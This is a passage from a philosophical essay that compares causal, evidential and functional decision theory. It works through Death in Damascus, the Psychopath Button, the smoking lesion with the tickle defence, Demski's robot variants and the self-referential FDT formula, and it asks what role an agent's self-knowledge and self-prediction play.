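This gets stranger in the Psychopath Button, another of Egan's cases and the one Paul was considering earlier. Pressing the button kills all psychopaths, and the agent thinks that only a psychopath would press it. Schwarz gives pressing a value of −90 if the agent is a psychopath and 10 if not, and doing nothing a value of 0. If the agent is 5% confident that it is a psychopath, pressing has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, so it looks better than doing nothing. But as the agent leans towards pressing,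 it becomes more confident that it is a psychopath, and pressing looks worse. If pressing is a sure sign of psychopathy and refraining is a sure sign of its absence, the two options look equally good when the agent is 10% confident that it will press, since 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0.

Schwarz concludes that CDT here recommends a state of indecision, 90% inclined towards doing nothing and 10% towards pressing, rather than either act. He thinks the main purpose of decision theory is to recommend states of mind. In nearly every realistic case the recommended state is a settled decision to do one thing, so we can talk as though the theory had recommended the act.

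Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, asks how anyone could be 90% confident of doing one thing while being indifferent between it and the alternative. He suggests that such a person would no longer be the author of her act. Schwarz answers with the case of Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally good stacks of hay. The ass can resolve to eat from the left-hand stack, and will then be confident of doing so while remaining indifferent. This only partly answers Ahmed, because the ass is confident as a result of having made up its mind, while the person at the button is still undecided.

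Schwarz also suggests that in such cases a chancy process below the level of conscious reasoning selects the act. On this account, the agent has full control over how inclined it is toward each act but only probabilistic control over what its hand does. If so, the 10% is an ordinary prediction about that process. Schwarz contrasts this with a view he attributes to Frank Arntzenius, that being undecided is just being uncertain what one will do. On Joyce's view, the agent's credences about its acts are predictions while it is still deliberating. Once it has reached equilibrium, they measure the relative strength of its motives, and it may rationally perform any act that still has positive probability.

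So Joyce would let the man in Damascus go to either city. Arntzenius agrees that deliberation can end with credence divided between acts. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the regret that follows counts against the act, which Joyce denies. Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both accounts because they think deliberation should settle on an option.

Ahmed also argues that CDT must recommend pressing the button. Call the original button A, and suppose a second button, B, does the same thing for a small fee, but pressing it wouldn't show that the agent is a psychopath. Everyone agrees that pressing B is better than doing nothing. In a forced choice between A and B, CDT favours A, because it saves the fee whether or not the agent is a psychopath. So pressing A should also be better than doing nothing.

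Schwarz replies that pressing A doesn't have the same value in both choices. With a fee of 1, the forced choice pays as follows:

| | Psychopath | Not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press A | −90 | 10 |
| Press B | −91 | 9 |

An agent that knows it follows CDT will predict that it will press A, conclude that it is probably a psychopath, and expect about −90. When the alternative is doing nothing, the same agent is only 10% confident of pressing A, and pressing it is worth 0. What the agent expects itself to do depends on what else is on offer, and in this problem the value of the act depends on that expectation. The reply works, but it makes self-prediction part of the defence of CDT, at least for these cases. (Ahmed doubts that they add anything to the dispute. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb-type cases haven't already refuted CDT, then Egan's cases don't either.)

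One version of CDT doesn't require the agent to predict its actual choice. For each act, the agent supposes that it performs that act and works out how much better or worse the act would do than the alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gallow and David Barnett both propose choosing the act that scores higher on this measure, called its degree of ratifiability. If the agent supposes that it presses, it expects −90 from pressing and 0 from doing nothing, so pressing scores −90. If it supposes that it refrains, it expects 0 from refraining and 10 from pressing, so refraining scores −10. Refraining scores higher, so the agent should refrain. The calculation uses no credence about what the agent will actually do. In Damascus both cities score −980, so the measure doesn't help the man choose. Jack Spencer objects that in some cases the proposal forbids an option that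 the agent is going to take and that has better prospects than all the others.

### When expecting to do something makes it the better act

In another version of the case, a benefactor replaces Death and leaves a gift worth 1,000 in whichever city she has predicted the man will be in. She too is right 99% of the time. Going to Aleppo is now worth 10 + 980q, and staying in Damascus is worth 990 − 980q. If he starts with q at 0.6, going is worth 598 and staying is worth 402. He becomes more inclined to go, which raises q and makes Aleppo look better still, until he is certain that he will go. If he had started at 0.4, the same process would have left him certain that he would stay.

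Both men follow CDT, but knowing this wouldn't help either of them work out where he is going, because following CDT is consistent with either outcome. A record of past behaviour is more useful here than the theory. A man who has gone to Aleppo on six of ten earlier occasions has a reason to start with a credence of 0.6 that he will go there again, and everything else follows from that credence.

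Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, examine theories that imply Decision Dependence, their term for the claim that what you ought to do at a time sometimes depends on what you believe you will do at that time. The "ought" here is subjective, meaning that it depends on how you believe the world to be, so a hungry guest who has no idea that the hors d'oeuvres carry botulism subjectively ought to eat them.

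CDT implies this if the man may act on whatever value of q he happens to have. If he thinks he will go, he ought to stay in the version with Death and go in the version with the benefactor. Going because he thinks he will go seems like a bad way to make a decision.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes a defender of credences about one's own acts who agrees that "I am likely to do A, so I should do A" is always a fallacy. He denies that decision theory licenses this inference, because an act's probability doesn't enter into the calculation of its expected utility. That is true of Lewis's formula. The man with the benefactor reasons that he is likely to go to Aleppo, that she has therefore probably left the gift there, and that he should go where the gift is. His conclusion depends on the middle step, which is a belief about where the gift is. If he learned that it was in Damascus,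 he would go to Damascus, however sure he had been that he would go to Aleppo.

A critic might say that this doesn't remove the oddity altogether, because the belief about the gift is supported only by the belief about the act. Requiring the agent to deliberate fully before acting helps in the Death problem, where a man who isn't already certain what he will do ends at 0.5 wherever he starts, so the advice no longer depends on his initial guess about himself. In the benefactor problem, the advice still depends on that guess. When a problem has several stable states, Schwarz prefers to accept only the best of them by some measure. This would favour staying if the gift were slightly larger in Damascus, but it leaves the man with both options when the gifts are equal.

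### Can a deliberating agent have credences about its own choice?

All of this assumes that an agent can have a credence like q while it is still deliberating. Isaac Levi, Itzhak Gilboa and, in his early work, Wolfgang Spohn deny this. In Levi's phrase, deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* distinguishes a weak thesis, that a deliberating agent doesn't assign probability 0 or 1 to its options, from a strong thesis, that it assigns them no probabilities at all.

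The weak thesis has some appeal even within Skyrms's model, because the man who was certain of going to Aleppo could no longer respond to his own calculations. Only the strong thesis threatens q. Spohn thought that "probably anyone will find it absurd" to assign subjective probabilities to things under one's own control. Hájek quotes this in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* and replies that he does not find it absurd.

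Spohn's main argument concerns bets. Many philosophers measure a person's credence in a proposition by the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on it. Rabinowicz reconstructs how this breaks down when the bet is on her own act. Say that act A is worth $10 to her and act B is worth $12, and offer her two tickets:

| Ticket | Price | Pays if she does A | Net gain | Value of A with the ticket | Does she buy? |
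|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $97 | $100 | $3 | $13 | Yes |
| Second | 1 cent | $1 | 99 cents | $10.99 | No |

She buys the first ticket because owning it makes A better than B, so she will do A and collect. She refuses the second because she would still do B and lose her cent. Buying the first ticket implies that her credence in A is at least 0.97, while refusing the second implies that it is at most 0.01. Her willingness to bet depends only on the net gain, so she has no fair betting price for A. If credences are betting prices, she therefore has no credence in A.

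Rabinowicz points out that the argument works only on the unstated premise that the agent is certain she will perform whichever act has the highest expected utility. Otherwise she couldn't count on collecting the $100. So an argument that she can't predict her choice relies on her being able to predict what she would choose if she held each ticket. This doesn't refute Spohn outright, since a defender could offer the argument as a reductio ad absurdum. But a simpler reading is that she expects to do B without a ticket, and the first ticket changes what she is going to do.

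According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce replies that a bet on one's own act can change the act's probability, much as a warm thermometer can heat the liquid it is meant to measure. The liquid still had a temperature beforehand. Rabinowicz adds that credences and bets may be less closely connected than the argument needs. This connection seems to me the argument's weak point, and a reader sympathetic to Levi may concede that, but Levi has another argument.

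One argument that deliberation crowds out prediction is that credences about one's own choice would be useless, because an agent doesn't need the probabilities of its options to choose between them. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* defends the thesis against Rabinowicz. In it, Levi holds that one can't coherently deliberate about an act and predict it at the same time. Death in Damascus looks like a direct counterexample to the charge of uselessness, since the man needs a credence about which city he will choose, or something that commits him to one, to get any advice from CDT. Levi would reject the example, because he thinks Newcomb's problem itself, and the causal and evidential theories that address it, rest on mistaken assignments of probability to the agent's acts.

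Hájek raises several problems for the strong thesis. Suppose that in the morning someone gives herself an even chance of ordering red wine tonight. Under the thesis, she must lose that credence when she starts to deliberate at dinner, though she has learned nothing relevant, and she has a credence again once she has chosen. The usual rules for revising beliefs on evidence don't allow either change. And even while deliberating, she surely thinks she is more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol.

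The gaps in an agent's credences also extend beyond her own choice. If she believes her twin will choose as she does, she can't have a credence about the twin's choice, because it would give her one about her own. The same reasoning applies to Death's appointment book. A man who trusts its predictions can't have a credence about where Death will be, because he can't have one about where he himself will go. CDT's formula then has no weights, so it gives him no advice. The strong thesis therefore removes CDT's advice in exactly the cases where self-prediction seemed to matter, though CDT can still give advice where one act dominates, as in Newcomb's problem.

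A defender of the thesis can retreat to a weaker version, which Rabinowicz considers, on which a person keeps the prediction as an observer of herself but can't use it as a chooser. This explains what happens to the morning's credence at dinner. It doesn't help the man in Damascus, who needs the prediction to make his choice. Vavova similarly describes the thesis as the claim that it isn't rational to take predictions of one's own act into account when deliberating, which is narrower than the claim that one can't have them.

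The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Liu and Price, who defend the thesis, connect it with the "transparency" of one's own present states of mind. If someone asks whether you believe that it will rain, you check the sky rather than examine your own mind. Similarly, an agent who asks herself whether she will order the red wine tends to answer by considering whether *to* order it. Liu and Price see the same idea behind Joyce's principle of evidential autonomy, under which an agent need not follow the evidence of her past. The two sides still disagree about whether the number she reaches in this way is a credence, with consequences for her bets and schedule, or only a report of how her deliberation is going.

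### Predicting oneself later, and predicting oneself now

Most who hold that deliberation crowds out prediction apply the claim only to the present choice. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, recalls the familiar Professor Procrastinate, who predicts that he won't write a review he has strong reason to write. Suppose he is deciding today whether to accept the commission. Accepting and writing the review would be worth 10, accepting and failing to write it −5, and declining 0. If his credence that he would write it after accepting is 0.2, accepting is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2, so according to CDT he should decline.

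Hieronymi is more interested in cases where people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. Suppose the professor has reformed. He is 95% confident that he will write the review, because he knows that writing it will be the best act by CDT's standards when the time comes and that he now acts by those standards. Accepting is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25. His belief that he will be following CDT next month changes what CDT advises today because it affects what he expects accepting to cause. A belief about a reliable co-author would work in the same way.

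Rabinowicz finds the same division in game theory. Theorists often assume that the players' rationality is common knowledge, which implies that each player knows he is rational himself. Rabinowicz argues that in games where everyone moves once, each player only needs to believe that the *others* are rational, that they believe the same of him, and so on. A player can work out which move is rational without assuming that he will make it. In games where players move more than once, he may need to predict his own later choices, and he may then have to assume that he will choose rationally.

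If Levi and Spohn were right, an agent couldn't settle its present choice by reasoning from the premise that it follows CDT. Suppose an agent is certain of that premise and has worked out that CDT recommends taking both of Newcomb's boxes. It is then committed to being certain that it will take both, which even the weak thesis rules out while the choice is open. An agent that is only 90% sure it will do as CDT recommends, and knows what that is, must still be at least 90% sure that it will take both, which the strong thesis rules out. To go on deliberating, the agent would have to set the premise aside, or at least stop drawing that conclusion from it. It would have to choose by comparing its options, and could use the premise to explain the choice afterwards.

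If they are wrong, the agent can keep the premise and use it to predict its own choice. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction doesn't change which act is better. In Death in Damascus, it can lead the man to a credence of 0.5 in going to each city. CDT's formula then ranks the two cities equally, and the premise gives him no reason to prefer either.

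## Does an EDT agent need to know its own theory?

A CDT agent takes both of Newcomb's boxes whatever it believes about itself. An EDT agent's beliefs about itself can matter more, because what it already knows about itself can change what an act indicates about the world. Philosophers often study this with the smoking lesion problem, mentioned in the comparison of EDT with FDT.

### The smoking lesion

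In this imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer. A lesion causes cancer and also inclines people to smoke. Among people who have the lesion, smokers are no more likely to get cancer than non-smokers, and the same goes for people who don't have it. (The Alignment Forum's entry *Smoking Lesion* calls the example needlessly confusing and recommends an equivalent one about toxoplasmosis.)

*Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (Cavalcanti, 2009) gives figures for a version of the smoking lesion problem, adapted from the philosopher Huw Price, in which a gene replaces the lesion. Fred values smoking at 1 and cancer at −100. The gene is present in 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers. Suppose for simplicity that everyone with the gene gets cancer and nobody else does.

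| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −99 | 1 |
| Abstain | −100 | 0 |

Smoking is better by 1 in both columns, and Fred can't affect which column he is in. CDT therefore tells him to smoke. If he applies EDT using the figures for the whole population, he gets:

- Smoke: 0.2 × (−99) + 0.8 × 1 = −19
- Abstain: 0.02 × (−100) + 0.98 × 0 = −2

So he abstains. In general, the difference between the two values is

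V(smoke) − V(abstain) = 1 − 100 × [P(lesion | smoke) − P(lesion | abstain)]

EDT recommends abstaining whenever the probability of the lesion is more than one percentage point higher given smoking than given abstaining. Here the difference is 18 points.

### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT reply that Fred has left out some of his evidence. Suppose the lesion makes people smoke only by giving them an urge to smoke, or "tickle". Fred can notice whether he has this urge before he decides. These invented figures for 2,000 people match Cavalcanti's percentages:

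| | Smokers | Smokers with the lesion | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel the urge | 800 | 200 (25%) | 80 | 20 (25%) |
| Don't feel it | 200 | 0 | 920 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 1,000 | 20 (2%) |

The last row shows the correlation that worried Fred. But it disappears within each of the other rows, because smokers have the lesion more often only as a result of feeling the urge more often. Once Fred notices that he has the urge, his credence that he has the lesion should be 25% whether he smokes or not. The urge screens off smoking from the lesion, and EDT's values become:

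- Smoke: 0.25 × (−99) + 0.75 × 1 = −24
- Abstain: 0.25 × (−100) + 0.75 × 0 = −25

EDT now recommends smoking by the same margin as CDT. If Fred had noticed that he had no urge, smoking would have been worth 1 and abstaining 0. The urge is bad news because it raises his credence in the lesion from 11%, the figure for the whole group, to 25%. But he already knows about the urge when he chooses, and abstaining can't lower that credence. According to Cavalcanti, Terence Horgan made this argument in 1981.

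But a lesion needn't produce anything that feels like a tickle. It might make smoking seem sophisticated or cancer less frightening. Ellery Eells and Price developed more general versions of the defence to cover such cases. They start from the idea that a rational agent acts on its beliefs and desires. A lesion can then influence the agent's choice only by influencing those beliefs and desires, so an agent that already knows its beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the lesion from its act.

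The same argument applies to predictors. If the agent knows everything about itself that the predictor used, it can work out the prediction. Cavalcanti's example is a program with access to all the relevant parts of its own algorithm. It could never be in a Newcomb-type case, because it would know in advance what the predictor expected and would learn nothing more about the prediction from its own act.

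### When the lesion affects the rule

Two people with the same beliefs and desires can choose differently if one follows CDT and the other follows EDT. An agent that knows its beliefs and desires may therefore still learn from its act which theory it follows. This matters if the lesion affects which theory the agent follows.

In another group of 2,000 people, everyone shares Fred's urge, beliefs and desires. Half follow CDT and half follow EDT, but nobody knows which theory they follow. The lesion makes people more likely to follow CDT, and 40% of the CDT followers have it, compared with 5% of the EDT followers. The CDT followers smoke and the EDT followers abstain, except that 1% of each slip and do the opposite.

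Fred follows EDT, but he doesn't know it. If he smokes, he is probably one of the CDT followers, and the probability that he has the lesion is 39.65%. If he abstains, it is 5.35%. He therefore abstains, like most EDT followers in the group. Now suppose that he alone becomes certain that he follows EDT.

| What Fred believes about himself | P(lesion) if he smokes | P(lesion) if he abstains | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
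|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is equally likely to follow CDT or EDT | 39.65% | 5.35% | −38.65 | −5.35 |
| He certainly follows EDT | 5% | 5% | −4 | −5 |
| He certainly follows CDT | 40% | 40% | −39 | −40 |

In the second row, Fred's deliberation includes the premise "I follow EDT", which reverses EDT's advice even though smoking dominates abstaining. Under CDT, such a premise could never reverse the advice when one option dominates the other.

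In the third row, Fred is wrong about himself, but his false belief changes the advice in the same way as the true one did. It does so because he is certain of it, and an act can't be evidence about a question he considers settled. Being fairly sure isn't enough. If he is 90% confident that he follows EDT and takes the group's habits as a guide to his own, smoking still makes it about 92% likely that he follows CDT, so he abstains.

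Horgan considered a similar change to the story, in which the gene makes people tend to choose smoking when they face this very problem. He found the change implausible but conceded that it gets around the tickle defence. He thought giving up smoking would then be rational, even though it wouldn't cause the better outcome.

### Agents who don't know their own minds

In his 1981 paper, Lewis granted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought a theory of choice should also apply to people who are only partly rational. Someone may not know what she wants, or may have motives that introspection doesn't reveal. We can still ask what she should do, and according to EDT, she should give up a harmless pleasure in the smoking case for the sake of good news.

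Such people aren't hard to find. Most of the students who changed how long they kept an arm in cold water denied doing so on purpose.

An evidentialist could accept EDT's advice for these people, as Horgan did for his altered gene. If Fred knows nothing about his urges or his reasoning, then smoking is evidence that he will get cancer, and under EDT he should respond to the evidence he has. This position is consistent, but a causal decision theorist will find it no more persuasive than the original calculation.

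In a chapter on realistic examples in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed discusses the tickle defence alongside medical cases and uses it to argue that EDT and CDT recommend the same choice in them. The causal decision theorist must then describe a lesion that affects the choice other than through a motive the agent is aware of. The more unusual the lesion has to be, the less anyone can rely on ordinary intuitions about smoking to show that EDT is wrong. But Lewis needs only an ordinary failure of self-knowledge. If the lesion works through an urge that Fred has but doesn't recognise, he will go on using the 20% and 2% from the whole population.

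Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, makes a proposal that would help even this version of Fred. On his view, part of what causation is is that beliefs about it constrain the conditional credences EDT uses. If Fred believes that smoking has no influence on whether he has the lesion, he shouldn't let P(lesion | smoke) differ from P(lesion | abstain) when he deliberates, whatever he knows about his urges. An evidentialist who accepts this agrees with the causal decision theorist in realistic cases and takes one box in the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem, where Price thinks we should say that the causation itself is strange. Price expects experts on both sides to suspect a verbal trick. The proposal removes the need for self-knowledge by letting causal beliefs into EDT, which many evidentialists wanted to avoid.

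A causal decision theorist may suspect that the tickle defence relies on causal reasoning. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, distinguishes naive EDT, which uses correlations uncritically, from sophisticated EDT, which in effect holds fixed whatever produces a misleading correlation. The urge lies on the causal path from gene to smoking, so holding it fixed has the same effect as holding the gene fixed. Vassend concludes that sophisticated EDT imitates CDT.

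An evidentialist can answer that Fred doesn't need a causal diagram to take the urge into account, because he should take everything he knows into account and he knows he has the urge. But this answer doesn't apply if he doesn't know about the urge. He could then still hold the lesion fixed by using his overall credence of 11% for both acts, which would make smoking worth −10 and abstaining −11. That would be CDT's calculation, though, and his evidence alone gives him no reason to do it.

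### Knowing too much

So far, more self-knowledge has brought EDT closer to CDT, but an EDT agent can use only a limited amount of it. An agent that knew its decision theory, credences and utilities, and could work out what followed from them, would know what it was about to do and so have a credence of zero in doing anything else.

If Fred is certain that he will abstain, P(lesion | smoke) is 0/0, which is undefined. The value of smoking under EDT is then undefined too, so he can't compare it with abstaining. An agent can use EDT's formula to compare its options only if it is uncertain which one it will take, whether or not all deliberation requires this uncertainty.

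CDT doesn't have this problem, because its weights aren't conditional on the act. A CDT agent that is certain it will take both of Newcomb's boxes can still calculate what taking one would be worth.

Evidentialists can't fill in the missing value arbitrarily. Suppose an agent must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and is certain that it will take the $5. It can't calculate the expected value of taking the $10, so it could set that value to $0 and then take the $5, just as it expected. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* avoids this by considering policies that give every act some positive probability, and letting the probabilities of the unchosen acts shrink towards zero. The agent gets $10 whenever it takes the $10, however unlikely that is, so the value in the limit is also $10.

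The smoking lesion is harder, because the limit depends on how the probability shrinks. Suppose Fred is certain that he follows EDT and will abstain, and has a 5% credence that he has the lesion. Now suppose we allow a tiny chance that he smokes by accident. If people with the lesion have such accidents exactly as often as everyone else, then P(lesion | smoke) stays at 5% however rare the accidents are, and smoking is better by 1. Fred then can't remain certain that he will abstain. But if people with the lesion have accidents ten times as often, P(lesion | smoke) is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95), or about 34%, and abstaining is far better. Fred's certainty that he will abstain doesn't determine which probability he should use.

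### Demski's robots

In his 2017 post *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Abram Demski argues that the classic smoking lesion problem is badly posed. The problem assumes that people with the lesion smoke more often, but if they were all EDT agents who understood the situation, they would have no inclination to smoke. The statistics must have come from people who choose in some other way, and an EDT agent would need a reason to think they apply to it.

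Demski's repaired version has two equally common types of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at 10, and the others value it at −1 because of the expense. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys all of them, whether they smoke or not. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. Each robot has one module that stores its beliefs and another that calculates the values of acts. The second module uses the robot's utilities, but the first has no access to them or to the calculation. So a smoke-lover acts on its love of smoking without knowing that it loves smoking.

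Demski deals with the undefined probabilities by having every robot explore, meaning it occasionally takes each option at random. Suppose the robots that dislike smoking smoke only when exploring, once in 1,000 times. If smoke-lovers smoked just as rarely, smoking would be no evidence about a robot's type, and smoking would be the better choice for smoke-lovers under EDT. If they smoked freely, smoking would be a near-certain sign of being on the list, and abstaining would be better. They are indifferent at a rate in between, which for these payoffs is about 1.5 times in 1,000. At that rate, a robot that smokes has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover, compared with about 50% for one that abstains.

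| Smoke-lover's theory | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.6 × (−90) + 0.4 × 10 = −50 | 0.5 × (−100) = −50 |
| CDT | 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40 | −50 |

CDT smoke-lovers smoke, and EDT smoke-lovers almost never do, although abstaining doesn't save any of them. If an EDT smoke-lover could find out what it likes, it would know the hunter was coming, compare −90 with −100, and smoke. Demski admits robots like these are badly designed, but he thinks people are somewhat like them because people don't fully know their own values either.

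In a comment on the post, Johannes Treutlein changed the payoffs so that the same ignorance hurts CDT instead. For a smoke-lover, smoking is now worth 10 if the hunter is going to kill it and −90 if not, and abstaining is worth 0 either way. The other robots never have a reason to smoke. A CDT smoke-lover that is 50% sure of its type values smoking at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40 and abstains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only a smoke-lover would smoke, so if it smokes it will certainly be killed, and smoking is worth 10. Since the hunter is in fact going to kill it, smoking is the better choice. Another commenter thought the CDT robot was right to be cautious, given how little it knows.

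Neither act dominates in Treutlein's case, which helps explain why CDT's advice depends on what the robot believes about itself. Once a CDT smoke-lover knows its type, it smokes too.

Treutlein also traced EDT's trouble in the original case to an inconsistency. The robot thinks it might not be a smoke-lover but uses a smoke-lover's utilities throughout. If it instead used each type's own utilities when considering that it might be that type, both types would do the same calculation and make the same choice, so smoking would not be evidence of a robot's type.

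### When EDT and CDT agree

Demski had a general explanation for these cases. In a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects, CDT cuts the arrows that lead into an act before supposing that the agent performs it. EDT leaves them in place, so supposing the act can provide evidence about its causes. If the agent has already observed all the causes of its decision, it has nothing left to learn about them, and cutting the arrows makes no difference. EDT and CDT can therefore disagree only when the agent hasn't observed some cause of its decision.

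In *Mixed Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, Demski shows that the agent only has to know its own *mixed strategy* (the probabilities with which it will take each option), not observe every cause, if nothing else directly influences the act. Any lesion, upbringing or decision theory then affects the act only through the strategy, so knowing the strategy screens off the act from all of them. Demski also requires that the strategy still look best once the agent knows it, and that every option have at least a small probability. He notes that only EDT needs this last condition, which keeps its conditional probabilities defined.

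Demski describes the proof as a version of the tickle defence. He also recognises that philosophers distinguish EDT from CDT because, as Lewis argued, a decision theory should still give advice when introspection fails.

The assumption that nothing else influences the act is strong. When Demski returned to the argument in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018), he called this the hardest remaining assumption to accept. If a predictor can foresee the outcome of an agent's random choice, knowing the probabilities doesn't tell the agent everything the predictor knew.

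Demski had already lost some confidence in the broader argument because of a case called XOR blackmail. An honest and reliable predictor sends a letter demanding $1,000. She explains that she sent it because either the agent's house has ruinous termites or the agent will pay, but not both. Paying is good evidence that there are no termites, so EDT recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing because the money can't affect the termites. An agent that sometimes paid as an experiment would find no termites each time it did, and might conclude that paying keeps them away. Demski thinks we have an intuitive notion of causation on which this conclusion would be wrong, but he doesn't know where that notion comes from.

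In Newcomb's problem, we can satisfy his assumptions by supposing that the predictor knows the agent's strategy but not how its random choice will turn out. Suppose an EDT agent knows that it will take both boxes 99% of the time. The predictor has probably left the closed box empty, and if the agent happens to take one box, that is no evidence that the box is full. Taking one box is then worth $10,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. If the agent instead knew that it would take one box 99% of the time, taking one would be worth $990,000 and taking both would be worth $991,000, so it couldn't consistently keep to that strategy.

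An EDT agent that doesn't know its own strategy takes one box, because its choice is evidence about what is in the closed box. Once it learns its strategy, its choice no longer gives it that evidence, so it takes both boxes, even though the extra $1,000 was also there before. A CDT agent takes both boxes whether or not it knows its strategy.

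## Why does functional decision theory need a model of the agent's own procedure?

An EDT agent that learns its own strategy may take both of Newcomb's boxes after all. An FDT agent can still leave the $1,000 behind even when it is certain that it will take one box and is therefore 99% sure that the closed box is full. The FDT agent uses its knowledge of itself at a different point in the calculation than the EDT agent does.

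### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares write FDT as

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

- a is an act the agent could choose, and argmaxₐ means "the a that makes the following quantity largest".
- V is the utility of the outcome, and E[V | …] is its expected value.
- x is what the agent has observed.
- P is the agent's set of credences, which cover mathematical questions as well as ordinary ones. An agent that hasn't yet added 6,288 and 1,048 can have a variable for the sum, with most of its credence on 7,336.
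- G is a graph, with arrows running from each variable to whatever depends on it.
- do is an operation from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To apply it, the agent sets one variable to a chosen value, follows the arrows that lead out of it, and recalculates everything they reach. It leaves the rest alone.

For each act, an FDT agent supposes that its own procedure returns that act, works out what would follow, and picks the act with the best result. A CDT agent instead uses do(Act = a), which sets the variable for what its body does. Levinstein and Soares summarize the difference in *Cheating Death in Damascus*: "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

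Some of the arrows in G represent causes, but FDT also needs arrows for what Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*. Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the world both add 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but both displays subjunctively depend on the sum, because if the sum were different, both displays would be different. If both calculators are also pink, that is only a coincidence. If the owner of one had bought a green calculator, the other would still be pink, so the graph has no arrow between their colours.

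### A formula that contains its own name

"FDT(P, G, x)" appears on both sides of the formula, but the agent doesn't need to know its choice before it can choose. On the right-hand side, the expression only names a variable in the agent's model. The agent can set that variable to "one box" and then to "two boxes" without knowing which one its procedure will return, just as someone can write "let n be the number of coins in the jar" before counting them.

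Another worry is that the agent's model has to describe the agent, which includes the model, which has to include another description, and so on forever. Programmers avoid this with a trick called quining. Here is a version in English:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out all of it, including the part in quotation marks. The instruction contains a copy of its first half and a method for rebuilding the rest, so it doesn't need a copy inside a copy. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can use an accurate description of itself in much the same way, whatever else it does.

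FDT's formula only requires an agent to work out what would follow from each output its procedure might return. An agent that instead tried to discover its output by running a copy of itself could get stuck in a loop, because that copy would run a copy of its own.

### One procedure behind two choices

In FDT's graph for the twins' game, a single variable represents the procedure that both players run. Arrows lead from it to the agent's choice and the twin's choice, and from both choices to the agent's payoff. If the agent sets the variable to "cooperate", both players cooperate and the agent gets 2. If the agent sets it to "defect", both defect and the agent gets 1. So the agent cooperates.

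The players don't have to be perfect copies. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent that matches one's choice 90% of the time. If a shared procedure accounts for the match, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor takes the twin's place. One arrow leads from the procedure to the agent's act and another to the predictor's forecast, which determines what is in the closed box.

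| | What the agent sets | What changes as a result | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Its act | Its payoff | $1,000,000p | $1,000,000p + $1,000 |
| FDT | Its procedure's output | Its act, the forecast, the closed box and its payoff | $990,000 | $11,000 |

FDT's figures are the same as EDT's, but FDT's depend on how the predictor made her forecast. Levinstein and Soares suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and that the predictor bases her forecast only on eye colour. The arrow to the forecast then comes from the agent's eye colour, so changing the procedure's output doesn't change the forecast, and a blue-eyed FDT agent takes both boxes. An EDT agent that knew its eyes were blue would do the same, but one that didn't know its eye colour might take one box, because doing so would be evidence that its eyes were brown.

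Yudkowsky and Soares call their FDT agent Fiona. She knows that FDT agents take one box, so she is 99% sure that the closed box is full. She still doesn't expect to get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. To evaluate that option, she sets her procedure's output to "two boxes" and recalculates the forecast, which makes the closed box 99% likely to be empty. She doesn't hold fixed her present confidence that the box is full, because it depends on her procedure returning "one box". She reasons this way without believing that her choice sends a signal into the past.

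### What the agent has to know about itself

Fiona doesn't need a prior opinion about what her procedure will return. Whether she starts with a credence of 1% or 99% that she will take one box, the values are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, because she replaces that credence when she sets the variable.

She does need to know which other processes compute the same function as hers. Suppose her credence is r that the predictor modelled her procedure, and that otherwise the predictor modelled a stranger's by mistake. Levinstein and Soares allow for this kind of doubt by averaging over the possible graphs, weighted by the agent's credence in each. If the predictor modelled Fiona, one box is better by $979,000. If she modelled the stranger, Fiona's output has no bearing on the forecast, and two boxes are better by $1,000. Fiona therefore takes one box if

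979,000r > 1,000(1 − r)

which holds when r is above 1/980, or about 0.1%.

So a belief about herself can change Fiona's choice in Newcomb's problem, though no such belief could change a CDT agent's. This belief is about where else her procedure runs, and she can hold it without knowing what philosophers call her theory. She only needs to think that the predictor modelled *this* procedure, whatever it is.

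A false belief about her theory could still harm Fiona more than it harmed Omar, the CDT agent who thought he followed EDT. Suppose Fiona is sure that she follows CDT. If the arrows in her graph still run from "this procedure" to her act and to the forecast, the belief changes nothing. But she might instead draw them from a variable for CDT's output. Setting FDT's output would then affect neither her act nor the forecast, so the formula would rate the two options equally.

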